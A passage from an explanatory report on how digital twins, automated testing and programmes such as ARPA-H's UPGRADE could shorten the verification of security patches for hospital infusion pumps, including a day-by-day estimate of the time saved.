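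Meeting the first condition adds little time if the manufacturer wrote a precise requirement when it designed the pump. Otherwise, someone has to find out during the emergency how long a valid message can be, perhaps by asking the company that makes the library server.

### Simulated devices and hospitals

A simulator can test a patch on many more combinations of devices and messages than a laboratory has room for. ARPA-H built its hospital programme, UPGRADE, partly around this idea. When it announced the programme, the agency planned to invest more than $50 million and aimed to get from detecting a flaw to safely deploying a patch in "a matter of days". The call for proposals, *Module Announcement; Universal PatchinG and Remediation for Autonomous DEfense (UPGRADE)* (2024), came out in July and covered devices including infusion pumps, patient monitors and imaging equipment.

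ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* lists the programme's four parts: a platform for managing vulnerabilities, digital twins of hospital equipment, automatic detection of flaws and automatic development of defences. A digital twin is a detailed software model of a particular device or system. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* names ten lead organisations and an initial commitment of up to $43 million, conditional on the teams meeting their milestones.

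| Main aim | Lead organisations |
|---|---|
| Plan, test and deploy fixes across a hospital | Siemens Healthineers, Vanderbilt University, Georgia Institute of Technology |
| Build digital twins of devices across a hospital system | Northeastern University |
| Analyse device software and find flaws | Hawksbill, HRL, Red Balloon Security |
| Create fixes or other protection | Aarno Labs, Galois, Trail of Bits |

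Some of the work continues the research on micropatches and proofs. Aarno Labs, Galois, Red Balloon Security and Trail of Bits built tools for DARPA's micropatching programme. Aarno Labs now aims to generate formally verified fixes for hospitals, and Trail of Bits plans to create several remedies for each flaw, which would give a hospital an alternative if one interfered with care.

Siemens Healthineers leads a project called SHIELD, with Siemens Corporation, Axonius and Kraetonics as partners. Its first phase has a budget of $6.9 million, according to the June 2026 press release posted by Hodson. SHIELD is meant to use large collections of medical records to simulate how patients and staff move through a hospital, and to work out which devices to patch first and when. It might find, for example, that a scanner is best updated on a Sunday morning, with urgent patients sent to another department.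 The team plans to work with hospitals ranging from well-equipped centres to rural ones with few resources.

SHIELD could therefore shorten the time between a patch's release and its installation, but it would not show that the patch is safe. These announcements describe aims and funding but give no measured results.

A digital twin is useful as evidence only if it behaves like the real device. If a twin of the pump processed messages perfectly but left out the delay when the memory chip is busy, a patch that is too slow would pass. The xv6 project shows how to check such a model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a detailed simulation of another processor, and checked that their model allowed every result they observed. The project also uncovered a bug in the official description of the RISC-V processor. Comparing a model with test results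 can expose errors in it but cannot prove that it has none.

For the pump, the manufacturer could do most of this comparison before any emergency. For each software version, it would send the same messages to the twin and a real pump, and correct the twin whenever their responses differed. It could then test a patch on thousands of simulated deliveries overnight. It would still need the real pump to test anything the twin does not model, such as heat, electrical noise or motor wear.

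### How short could a 30-day verification become?

All durations in the following estimate for the corrected pump patch are assumptions, in calendar days. The estimate applies only if the manufacturer already has good specifications, automated tests and a digital twin, the patch needs no new 510(k), and it passes every test on the first attempt.

| Step | Days now | Days with automation | Reason for the difference |
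|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis and requirements | 3 | 0.5 | An agent drafts them; engineers check them |
| Write the fix and its tests; review the code | 3 | 0.5 | The review takes most of the remaining time |
| Proofs, regression tests and simulation | 4 | 0.5 | Computers run them overnight |
| Wait for the test equipment | 4 | 1 | The manufacturer keeps a bench free for urgent fixes |
| Run the software on real pumps | 7 | 7 | A seven-day test takes seven days |
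| Trial with nurses in a simulated ward | 4 | 3 | Invitations go out sooner, but nurses still need time off the wards |
| Independent review and approval | 3 | 1 | The evidence arrives complete and in order |
| Records, signature and release | 2 | 0.5 | The build system assembles the records |
| Total, one step after another | 30 | 14 | |

The trial with nurses and half of the independent review can take place while the pumps are running in the laboratory, which brings the total down to 10.5 days. Faster agents would hardly reduce it further, because the laboratory test would still take a week even if all the desk work took no time.

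The manufacturer could shorten that test only by learning the same things sooner. Running seven pumps for one day gives as many hours of operation as running one pump for seven days, and is just as good for finding random faults, but it is worse for finding faults that build up. If a patch leaks 1 kilobyte of memory an hour and the pump has 120 kilobytes to spare, the pump fails after five days, so no one-day test will show the failure. But engineers who measure memory use would see 24 kilobytes missing after the first day. They could also set the pump's internal clock close to its maximum value instead of waiting weeks for it to reach that value.

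If such methods justified a two-day laboratory test, the trial with nurses would become the longest step and the total would be 6.5 days. That is probably the shortest plausible time for a simple change confined to the network processor. For a change to the code that drives the motor, a manufacturer would have good reason to keep the full week.

If one patch in five fails on real pumps, on average halfway through the week, each failure adds six days and the average total rises from 10.5 days to 12. Better automatic checks would therefore also save laboratory time, because fewer bad patches would reach that stage.

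Automation helps much less if a regulator has to review the change. If FDA took its target of 90 days to review a 510(k), the total would fall only from 120 days to about 100, unless a predetermined change control plan already covered the patch. The estimate also excludes the time after release, when a staged rollout may be needed and technicians may take months to reach every pump.

Still, cutting verification from 30 days to ten would change the decision for the fleet of 10,000 pumps. If the shorter verification catches as many faults, waiting for it is worthwhile as long as attackers succeed less than about 1.9 times a day. With 30-day verification, the limit was once every day and a half. A refinery that has to wait for its next shutdown to install the fix would gain far less.
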